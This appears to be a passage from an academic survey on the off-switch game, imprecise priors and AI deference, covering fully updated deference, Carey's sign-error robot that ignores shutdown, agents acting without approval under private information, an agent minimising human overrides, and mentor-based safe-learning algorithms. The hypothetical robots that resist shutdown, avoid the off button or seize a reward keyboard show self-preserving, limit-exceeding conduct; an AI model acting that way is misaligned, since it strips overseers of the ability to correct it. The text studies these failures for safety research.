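The maxmin assistant abstains because it has no settled probability for Alice's mistakes. If it spread its credence evenly over the values of *e* from 0 to 0.5, it would still be unsure of her error rate, but the average would be 0.25. Deferring would then be worth 11.5 or 1.5 under the two priors for the hotel, and maxmin would defer. Without that even spread, maxmin assumes an error rate of 0.5, as if Alice tossed a coin, and gives no weight to the possibility that she never errs.

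*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that when a robot has a single distribution for the human's irrationality and a single distribution for the value of its plan, its choice depends on only five statistics, whatever those distributions are. Alice's assistant has no single distribution for *e*, so it cannot reduce its problem to five numbers in this way.

Benavoli and colleagues object that the 2017 analysis unrealistically models an irrational human as someone who minimises utility. The hotel example is open to a similar objection, because Alice is as likely to err about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one. If her mistakes became rarer as the stakes rose, in the way Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, the highest error rate at which maxmin defers would rise modestly, from about 31% to about 36%. This would make no difference to an assistant that cannot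 rule out that Alice's choices are coin tosses.

A record of Alice's past answers would help. Suppose the assistant uses one of Walley's sets of priors for her error rate, with a prior weight equal to two earlier answers. After *k* mistakes in *n* answers, the top of its interval is (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 2). After four correct answers, the top is 0.33. A fifth lowers it to 0.29, which is low enough for the assistant to defer under maxmin. With a prior weight of 20, the assistant would need 46 correct answers before deferring. It must also be able to find out afterwards which answers were correct, which is hard when the question is what Alice wants.

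Imprecision about the goal can have the opposite effect. Neth described an assistant whose single prior for the hotel is uniform from −10 to 90. If Alice errs 2% of the time, that assistant values booking at 40 and deferring at 39.68, so it books without asking. If it also has a less confident prior, uniform from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and deferring 17.48 under that prior. A maxmin assistant then defers, because deferring has the higher minimum expectation across the two priors. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit it to book without asking, because booking is better by 0.32 under the first prior.

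An agent's uncertainty about its goal is therefore a poor guide to when it should defer. The same is true of systems without sets of priors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses learning to defer, a method for training a system to pass some cases to an expert. The best policy defers when the system's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the added loss from consulting the expert, so it doesn't simply defer the cases where the system is most uncertain. If the expert's error rate is imprecise, this comparison may give different results under different priors.

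### A question whose answer could point either way

Alice's answer was about the plan itself, but an agent may also ask a question without knowing how the answer bears on its goal. Suppose that, among firms like the one with the shared drive, half want their old files archived and half are preparing for an audit, but nobody has recorded how much the two groups overlap. A firm facing an audit might want a tidy drive for the auditors, or it might need every old file at hand. Archiving is worth 3 if the firm wants it and −1 if it doesn't. Before deciding, the assistant can ask the owner whether an audit is coming.

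This is Bradley and Steele's two-urn case with the owner's answer in place of the urn. Let *b* be the probability that the firm wants its files archived if an audit is coming. If no audit is coming, the probability is 1 − *b*, since the overall probability that the firm wants them archived is one half. Without asking, the assistant values archiving at exactly 1. After a yes it values archiving at 4*b* − 1, and after a no at 3 − 4*b*. If *b* could be anything from 0 to 1, a maxmin assistant would leave the files alone after either answer. As with the urns, it would therefore give up anything less than 1 to avoid asking.

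A maxmin assistant may avoid the question even if it knows which goal a yes would make more likely. Suppose *b* is between 0.6 and 1, so an audit makes it more likely that the firm wants its files archived. The assistant will archive after a yes and do nothing after a no. Before asking, this plan is worth 0.5 × (4*b* − 1), which could be as low as 0.7, so the assistant would rather archive without asking and get 1. If *b* is certainly above 0.75, the plan is worth more than 1 under every prior, and the assistant asks. If *b* is between 0.5 and 0.7, it will archive whatever the owner says, so asking makes no difference. In this example, the assistant avoids the question when its priors disagree about what it should do after one of the answers.

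The off-switch game doesn't have this problem if the human never errs. An approval then means U is at least 0 under every prior, and a refusal means U is negative under every prior, so the same next step is best under every prior. An assistant with a set of priors therefore has more reason to ask the owner whether she wants these files archived than to ask about her circumstances and infer the answer.

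As with the urns, maximality and E-admissibility allow the assistant to ask about the audit, but they may also allow it to accept a loss to avoid learning the answer.

### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

Neth points out that an agent can refuse to defer for two reasons. If the human's answer takes effect automatically, the agent may refuse because the answer could be misleading. If the agent hears the answer and then chooses for itself, it may refuse because it expects the information to make its later choice worse by its present standards. An expected utility maximiser that satisfies the conditions of Good's theorem never has the second reason, but a maxmin agent can have either.

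In the hotel example with *e* up to 0.5, committing to follow Alice's answer has a lower expectation of −5, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 0. After an approval, the lower expectation of booking is still −10, because at *e* = 0.5 her answer is no more informative than a coin toss. The assistant therefore does nothing, whether she approves or refuses. It is willing to hear Alice's answer, but not to commit to carrying out a plan if she approves it.

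Ignoring a refusal would be more dangerous, and maxmin makes an assistant less likely to do it. A maxmin assistant goes ahead after a refusal only if booking still has a positive expectation under every prior. Neth's confident assistant, which assigns Alice a 2% error rate, would still value booking at about 2.8 after she refused. Under the less confident prior, booking is worth about −18.5 after a refusal, so a maxmin assistant with both priors will comply even if nothing forces it to.

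Ye's argument that a resolute agent should always accept free evidence doesn't extend to a binding answer, because that argument relies on evidence adding to the plans the agent can follow. If the assistant hears Alice's answer but isn't bound by it, it can book only if she approves, book only if she refuses, book in either case, or never book. If her answer is binding, the assistant can only follow the first plan.

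An agent may also disregard the human because it is certain to follow its own plan. In the audit example, with *b* anywhere from 0 to 1, the best plan under maxmin is to archive the files whatever the owner says. Bradley and Steele compare an agent that foresees its later choices to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him jump overboard. A maxmin assistant has a similar reason to commit itself in advance. If it expects to hear about the audit anyway, it would accept a loss of up to 1 in exchange for a mechanism that archives the files regardless of the answer. This mechanism removes the assistant's incentive to avoid the question, but it also prevents the owner's answer from changing what happens.

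### When doing nothing does harm

So far, doing nothing has been worth 0. Suppose instead that Alice's flight lands at midnight. If nobody books a room, or if she turns down the assistant's proposal, she will spend the night at the airport, which is worth −30 to her.

An Alice who never errs will now approve any hotel worth more than −30 to her. Deferring then yields max(U, −30), which is still at least as good as acting or abstaining in every state. It may not be a good outcome, though. Under the unfavourable prior, a faultless Alice rejects the hotel 30% of the time, and deferring is worth −5.5. If she errs with an unknown probability up to 0.5, the comparison becomes:

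| Option | Favourable prior | Unfavourable prior | Lower expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | −10 | 4.5 |
| Abstain | −30 | −30 | −30 | 40.5 |
| Defer | 10.5 − 41*e* | −5.5 − 29*e* | −20 | 20 |

Under both maxmin and minimax regret, the assistant now books the hotel without asking. Maximality and E-admissibility rule out abstaining but permit either acting or deferring. Under maxmin, the assistant would defer only if it knew that Alice errs less than about 16% of the time, compared with 31% when doing nothing was harmless.

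If Alice's answer may be as random as a coin toss, the lower expectation of deferring is halfway between that of acting and the value of doing nothing, so a maxmin assistant never strictly prefers to defer. It abstains if doing nothing is worth more than −10, the lower expectation of acting, and acts on its own if doing nothing is worth less. The maxmin rule therefore stops it from booking when Alice has somewhere to sleep, but makes it book without her approval when she doesn't.

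Benavoli and colleagues allow for harmful inaction by giving the status quo its own utility. They also discuss switching off an aeroplane's autopilot, which is acceptable because a qualified pilot can take over. If no such person is available, they say, the surrounding infrastructure must be able to bring the system to a safe state. In the hotel example, a room that Alice could cancel for free would serve this purpose. It would raise the value of a refusal, and therefore of deferring, without changing the assistant's priors or decision rule.

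The timing of the question also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring can recover the most utility before the agent has committed itself, and may recover less as side effects build up. For example, if an assistant cancels Alice's old booking before asking about the new one, a refusal does more harm than it would have if the assistant had asked first.

### Whether AI agents should have sets of priors

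Neth thinks designers have a good reason to consider agents with sets of priors, since an AI system may not have enough information to assign precise probabilities. But such agents do not always value learning, so designers lose the guarantee that the agents will want to learn about human preferences. A referee suggested not building these agents if they are risky. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents to share those attitudes. He considers it a significant drawback if AI agents cannot do so safely.

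His argument is right about learning in general, but it affects the off-switch game less than it may seem to. When the human never errs and consulting her carries no penalty, deferring remains optimal under every prior, and a maxmin agent that hears her answer will follow it. Imprecision causes problems when the agent doesn't know how her answer bears on the plan, either because she may err at an unknown rate or because the question is indirect.

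Benavoli and colleagues reply that an agent with a single prior can learn incomplete preferences, because how an agent learns is distinct from what it learns. A lower expectation is a function that gives each act a value, so such an agent can even learn one from a person's choices, in the same way as it would learn a utility function.

This is a good answer to Neth's point about shared attitudes. If Alice prefers bets with known chances, as people often do with Ellsberg's urn, her assistant can learn this and choose as she would, without having a set of priors itself. The answer is weaker against his point about limited information, because the assistant must still start from a single prior.

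Their model also assumes that the robot knows how large the human's errors tend to be. Suppose a robot expects a new plan to be better than the status quo by 1, with a standard deviation of 2. If the human's error in judging each option has a standard deviation of 1, deferring improves on the status quo by 1.26 on average, so the robot asks her. If her error has a standard deviation of 3, the improvement is only 0.92, and the robot should carry out the plan without asking. A maxmin robot that knew only that the standard deviation of her error lay between 1 and 3 would also act without asking, because it would judge deferring by the worst case, 0.92.

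## Wrong priors, private information and the end of learning

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only evidence about what she wants. A robot that works for someone over months can learn from everything she does, and may eventually expect to learn nothing more from her corrections.

### When the agent has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised it as an objection to the approach of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute for general readers.

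Suppose a robot gives each of three goals a 1/3 probability of being the right one. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10, and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the robot off, they know which goal is right but are less capable, so they achieve 6. Guessing has an expected value of about 3.3, so the robot would rather let people switch it off than guess. But it can also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a result worth nearly 10. The robot therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to become certain later.

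Designers can't easily avoid this by making the robot's uncertainty permanent. The robot has reason to prefer people's choices to its own only if their behaviour reveals something about the right goal, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. Once it expects to learn no more, it acts on the average of the remaining candidate goals, as if that average were a fixed goal.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes a related point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. If the game has several rounds, shutdown ends the robot's learning and removes its later chances to act, a loss that a single-round game leaves out.

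Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that the robot in the example is right to resist. If its prior gave the true goal some probability and its model of human behaviour was correct, it will eventually learn what people want. They would then get 6 by switching it off, instead of nearly 10. Overruling such a robot is a mistake, so the only effect of an off switch would be to help people make that mistake.

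This reply is correct for the robot it describes, but it assumes that the true goal is among the candidates, that the robot correctly models how people's actions reflect their goals, and that people's behaviour is enough to tell the candidates apart. Someone who never saves for retirement may care little about old age or may lack willpower, and more observations of the same behaviour won't settle which. Designers who could guarantee all three assumptions would have little need for an off switch, because they want one in case they have made a mistake. Such a mistake can leave the robot as certain of the wrong goal as it would have been of the right one.

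A further assumption is that the goal includes whatever people value about staying in control. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that sees human overrides purely as a risk, not as evidence about its goal or corrections of its errors. If its goal is human welfare, it has a reason not to harm people, but it may still try to make overrides less likely, since it can do that without hurting anyone. Clark accepts that an uncertain, well-calibrated agent with a rational overseer does better by deferring.

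Russell's defenders could also say that human preferences are so complicated that the robot will take a long time to finish learning them. That would help if the robot resisted being switched off only after it had finished. But in the example, it resists as soon as it expects to learn more by staying on than people could achieve without it.

### When obedience costs value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formal version of the reply. In their model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot follows it or does something else. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the airport. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders.

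A robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never expects to do worse than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot's estimate approaches the true weights as it receives more orders, it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best choice. The robot gains more from disobeying in the long run if the human makes more mistakes, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

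Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still eventually performed as well as possible. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed.

Alice's hotel booking shows why missing features are worse than irrelevant ones. Suppose her assistant considers only price and distance, and assumes that she wants both to be low. She wants a quiet street, so she orders it to book a hotel that is more expensive and farther away. No weights on price and distance would make this hotel the best choice, so the assistant concludes that she made a mistake. An irrelevant feature would only give the assistant another possible explanation for her order.

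Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often it would have chosen the same action after estimating the weights from that order alone. If it uses the weights that make the order most probable, it should nearly always agree with the order. Frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot then continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

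### Errors that more evidence does not correct

The test only detects errors that make the human's orders look surprising. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for a single action. The human always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test, but whenever it chooses this action itself, it performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

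Carey's main example is a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her. With probability 0.1, the robot's program has a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

Since both values are greater than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Learning more about her doesn't help, because evidence that θ is 1 makes the robot value the action even more. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces the human's expected utility by 2.5. Even if the robot makes the best choice in all other cases, her expected utility is −1.05.

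Letting the human give a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it. The faulty robot would ignore the instruction because it values shutting down at 0, less than either value it might assign to the risky action. Carey next considers a robot hard-coded to obey the instruction. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

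But this protection fails if the robot can reach the risky action by a route where the human cannot shut it down. The faulty robot prefers that route because it expects people to press the button by mistake occasionally. A reward of 100 for shutting down would make even a working robot shut down, leaving the human with nothing. Designers could instead give the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, but fails if doing so raises it by 0.01.

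Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. For example, a robot that is certain θ is 0 will value the risky action at 2 and treat any order to stop as a mistake. The theorems about deference and obedience assume that the robot updates to correct beliefs about the human's preferences, so they don't apply to these robots.

The example does not show how common such errors are, and the loss of 50 is large enough for one rare fault to outweigh everything else. But it does answer the defence of robots that have finished learning, because the faulty robot can know θ exactly and still do what the human least wants. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified piece of code, so that it works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

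### Private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in a footnote that the two may have different information. That difference may give an agent a reason not to wait for approval, even if its prior is correct and the human is perfectly rational. However, a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still choose a disastrous plan if it lacked a fact that she had, so learning the goal doesn't remove every reason to defer.

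In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the robot also has information the human lacks. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

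| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well.

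The assistant gains by acting alone because the user doesn't know which code it has. On version 1.0, she would therefore refuse legacy code, although it works there. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the user everything it has observed, or if she already knows it.

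Between these extremes, giving either side more information or letting them communicate more never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message changes its behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. With more information, the two can choose better when to run the code, but this may require the assistant to act alone in some of those cases.

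Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can be a concern even though the user's payoff rises in these games, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. They acknowledge that they don't know how often such cases occur in practice, and their model has only one round and assumes that asking does not itself reduce the payoff.

Private information can also lead a robot to carry out a plan that it knows is dangerous. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She gives the hazard a probability of 0.3, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would stop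 the robot only if she put the probability above about 0.34. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects her to let it continue, so it goes ahead without asking.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked. The robot doesn't know how she weighs safety against speed, and it gives her actual priorities a probability of 0.5. With this shared understanding, asking would therefore be worth on average 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking.

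Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator may become more suspicious after seeing the results of earlier grabs, although accidents may have to happen first. The robot can also ask even when it expects her to ignore the question, so that she takes the next one more seriously. But the failure arises partly because the robot can only go ahead or ask. A robot that could abstain or report the broken bracket might avoid the accident in the first round.

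### Whether a set of priors helps

A set of priors can keep an agent deferring for longer. Suppose the owner of the shared drive never errs, but each question takes time worth 1 to her. Deleting the files gains 10 if she wants them gone and loses 40 if she doesn't. If the probability that she wants them gone is *p*, deleting them without asking is worth 50*p* − 40 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1, so the assistant should stop asking once *p* is above 0.975.

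Suppose the same question arises for one drive after another, and she always says yes. An assistant with a single prior, spread evenly over her possible rates of saying yes, will stop asking after 39 answers. A maxmin assistant with one of Walley's sets of priors will stop after 79 answers if the priors carry as much weight as two answers, and after 781 if they carry as much as 20. The maxmin assistant's reason to defer weakens as her answers narrow the set.

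The set may be so wide that it never narrows, a problem called belief inertia. The lowest value of *p* then stays at 0 however often the owner says yes. A maxmin assistant will never delete files without asking, but it will learn nothing from her answers. Because the lower expectation of asking is −1, it will do nothing rather than ask. It would be willing to keep asking only if her time were worth nothing. Under minimax regret, the assistant would ask every time, since asking never falls short of the best option by more than 1.

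Using a set of priors does not restore deference in the file-deletion game. Given how the user responds, running legacy code immediately is better than waiting by 3 if the version is 1.0. If it is 2.0, the two options are equally good. Acting without her therefore has the higher expected value under every prior that gives version 1.0 some probability.

A set also doesn't help if it leaves out the truth. Suppose Carey's faulty robot has a set containing every distribution over θ and chooses by maxmin. If the set never narrows, the lowest expectation of the risky action is 2. The robot expects only 1 from the safe action, so it ignores the human as before. If evidence narrows the set to the right value, θ = 1, the robot values the risky action at 54 and makes the same harmful choice.

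The robot would choose the safe action if its set included priors that gave enough probability to the sign error. But its designers would have to anticipate that error and any others that could matter. As Carey points out, exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors of their own.

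## Algorithms that plan for the worst case or ask for help

The off-switch game shows what a robot with a given prior should do, but designers also need a procedure for an agent that starts out knowing little and learns as it acts. Some proposed agents plan for the worst model in a set, others ask a human about unfamiliar situations, and one does both.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for environments where nobody can list every bad outcome in advance. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and can hand any step to a mentor. The mentor then chooses the action herself, whereas the overseer in the off-switch game approves or rejects the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on a human who only watches and intervenes, because she may fail to recognise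 a dangerous series of actions, even one she would never have started herself.

The agent begins with a prior over a large collection of world models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history. It has a second prior over models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates both priors by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed level β, such as 0.95.
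3. It finds the plan with the highest lower expectation across the models it kept. Call that lower expectation Y.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates X, the reward it would expect if that mentor acted in that world.
5. It draws a random positive number Z, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

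Suppose Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent's best plan is worth 0.5 in the worst case and the mentor seems to be worth 0.8, the agent defers with probability 15%. If the mentor seems to be worth only 0.6, the probability falls to 5%.

Step 3 is maxmin expected utility, but the set of models comes from a single prior. The agent drops models that the evidence has made improbable, so the set can narrow, which avoids belief inertia. But somebody has to choose the cutoff β. A low β keeps only the most probable models, while a β close to 1 also includes very unlikely ones. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

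The comparison in step 5 favours the mentor because the agent judges its own plan by the worst model in the set but judges the mentor by a model drawn at random. Alice's maxmin assistant did nothing because it assumed the worst about her error rate, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent would often hand the decision to her.

### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own plan eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring approaches 0. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

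(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world model, and *c* measures how *w* compares with the prior probability of a "doom" model, which matches the true model until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

The proof depends on the doom model, which predicts the same observations as the true model until E happens. No evidence before then can make the doom model less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that would cause E at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it.

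Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1. To keep the probability of causing E below 1%, β must then be above 0.99999. If the mentor first acts alone until the probability of the true model reaches 0.5, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

The theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's world models, and the performance results also require the mentor's true policy to be among the mentor models. Cohen and Hutter make the first requirement easier to meet by including every world model that a program can simulate within limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to detect E within similar limits. But no real computer could run an agent with so many models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. They also give no limit on how long the agent will take to match the mentor or stop needing her.

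The theorem also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of accident will also avoid a new kind of success if its prior gives the two doom models equal weight. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time for any β.

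This agent is uncertain about the world, including what its reward measures. Suppose an operator enters the reward on a keyboard. Under one world model, the reward is whatever number someone types, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. Under another, the reward is how satisfied the operator is, and seizing the keyboard would earn very little. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. If both models are in the pessimistic agent's set, it values this plan by the second model and has no reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and warn readers not to rely on it.

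### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that does not use the enormous prior. The agent has no world model and never observes a reward. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities over all rounds is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

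In ordinary learning theory, the average regret per round only has to approach 0, which allows any number of mistakes if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach 0 as the number of rounds T grows, and they want the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but knowing which one doesn't help an agent identify the safe action in the next section. The wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks the mentor 100 questions must guess in at least 99% of the sections, so it is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 4 in a million, whereas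 the mentor always avoids it.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. (The precise condition is finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated.) The agent gives each policy in the class a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with one of the mentor's answers. It asks a few questions at random to keep the weights up to date. In each round, it uses the weights to propose an action, then looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the proposed action.

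Learning from the mentor's answers keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. The second effect depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, applying what the mentor did in one situation to another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

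If *n* numbers describe each situation, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). With one number, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). So as the number of rounds T grows, the agent becomes safer relative to the mentor and asks in a smaller share of rounds. The guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

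### Mistakes that change the future

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, but an agent usually has other work to do as well. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent's actions change which situations it meets later, and it is never reset. In the paper's simplest example, one of two actions leads permanently to "Heaven", where every reward is high, and the other leads permanently to "Hell", where every reward is low. An agent with no prior knowledge and nobody to ask cannot tell which action leads where.

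Some earlier definitions of regret judge an agent only on the situations it reaches. An agent in Hell would then score perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place and follows her own path. If she goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as possible.

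The proof reuses the earlier result. Each time the agent departs from what the mentor would do, it slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward per round by ending up in a worse state. Its regret over T rounds is therefore at most T + 1 times the total harm in the catastrophe model, which is the increase in the chance of catastrophe summed over all rounds. If a method's total harm approaches 0, its average regret per round does too.

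Both the regret and the number of questions now grow roughly as T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when *n* is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over a million rounds allows questions in 3% of rounds if one number describes each situation (*n* = 1), 53% if ten numbers do, and 93% if a hundred do. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent some data before it starts could considerably reduce the number of questions.

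The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Suppose a medical system has seen a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and now sees one of 3.1 mm. The two probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, treating them as similar could be disastrous. Plaut and colleagues answer that a suitable description of the X-rays would then place the two spots far apart. The assumption then holds, but only if the similarity measure already reflects the jump. They compare having such a measure to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

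This agent asks for help because it has no sufficiently similar precedent, not because it is unsure what the mentor wants, and it asks even if its candidate policies all agree. An agent that was confidently wrong about its goal would therefore still ask in a new situation, as long as it recognised the situation as new. But this agent never aims to do better than the mentor. Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent with a mentor can eventually earn the highest possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Her result requires finite numbers of situations and hypotheses, as Plaut and colleagues point out.

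### Infra-Bayesianism and consistent plans

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses by maxmin, but its update rule stops it from abandoning its plans.

A maxmin agent that updates each prior separately loses sight of the hedge that made the bet on the two urns attractive, because it considers only what could still happen after the evidence arrives. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps two further pieces of information from each prior. One is the probability that the prior gave to the evidence, and the other is the utility it expected in the cases that did not occur. After learning E, the agent gives an option *f* the value

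min over *p* in *C* of [ *p*(E) × E_p(*f* given E) + *p*(not E) × E_p(*g* given not E) ]

where *C* is the set of priors and *g* is what the agent would have done if E had been false. Up to a change of scale, this is the lower expectation of the whole plan.

In the two-urn case, suppose the agent planned to bet on either urn, and it now learns that the coin selected X. If *b* is the probability of black given X, the bet is worth 4*b* − 1 on X and 3 − 4*b* on Y, so the agent values betting at

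0.5 × (4*b* − 1) + 0.5 × (3 − 4*b*) = 1

for every *b*. Declining is worth 0.5 × (3 − 4*b*), which could be as low as −0.5. The agent therefore takes the bet as planned, and it has no reason to pay to remain ignorant.

This gives the resolute behaviour that Ye discusses, and it faces the same objection. The agent knows the urn is X and has no idea what X contains, yet it bets because of what it would have won or lost had the urn been Y. Like other resolute agents, it gains nothing from the evidence in this case.

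### Learning from partial descriptions

Infra-Bayesianism also addresses the problem of a set that leaves out the truth. An agent that is smaller than its environment cannot hold an exact model of it, and people are especially hard to model. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but they can't describe people, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot.

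Each of the robot's hypotheses therefore gives a set of distributions for each action. One hypothesis might be that the left corridor is clear at least 70% of the time, and the right one at least 40%. The true probability can vary from day to day within these limits, even in ways designed to thwart the robot. If getting through is worth 1, the left corridor is worth 0.7 in the worst case under this hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best such worst-case value under a true hypothesis. A robot with low regret will earn at least about 0.7 per trip, but it isn't guaranteed 0.9 even if the corridor is in fact clear 90% of the time. If it also considers the true hypothesis that the left corridor is clear at least 85% of the time, the guarantee rises to 0.85.

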